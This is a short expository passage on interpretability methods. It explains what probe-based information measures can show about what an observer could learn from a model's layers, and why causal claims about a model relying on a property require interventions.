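A measure of information is enough to support a claim about what an observer could learn. If a probe recovers an object's size from 20 logits on new pictures, someone with those logits can learn the size, whether or not the model used it. Such a measure can also support the claim that speech sounds are easier to read linearly from one layer than from another, provided the probes had enough data. Both claims are about a stated observer, so a researcher can defend them without arguing that this observer is right for every purpose.

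If a layer's vectors have zero mutual information with a property, and later layers receive no other input, those layers cannot depend on the property. A low score from a linear probe does not support this conclusion, because the later layers are nonlinear and may use information that the probe cannot extract.

Researchers need an intervention to show that the model relies on a property, where in the network an effect arises, or what would happen if the property were removed. This is true even when a probe is perfectly accurate or the observer is the model's own output matrix. If an intervention changes the answer, the model responds to what the researcher altered, which may include more than the intended property. If the answer does not change, the model may not use the property, or it may have a second copy in a form that the probe could not find.
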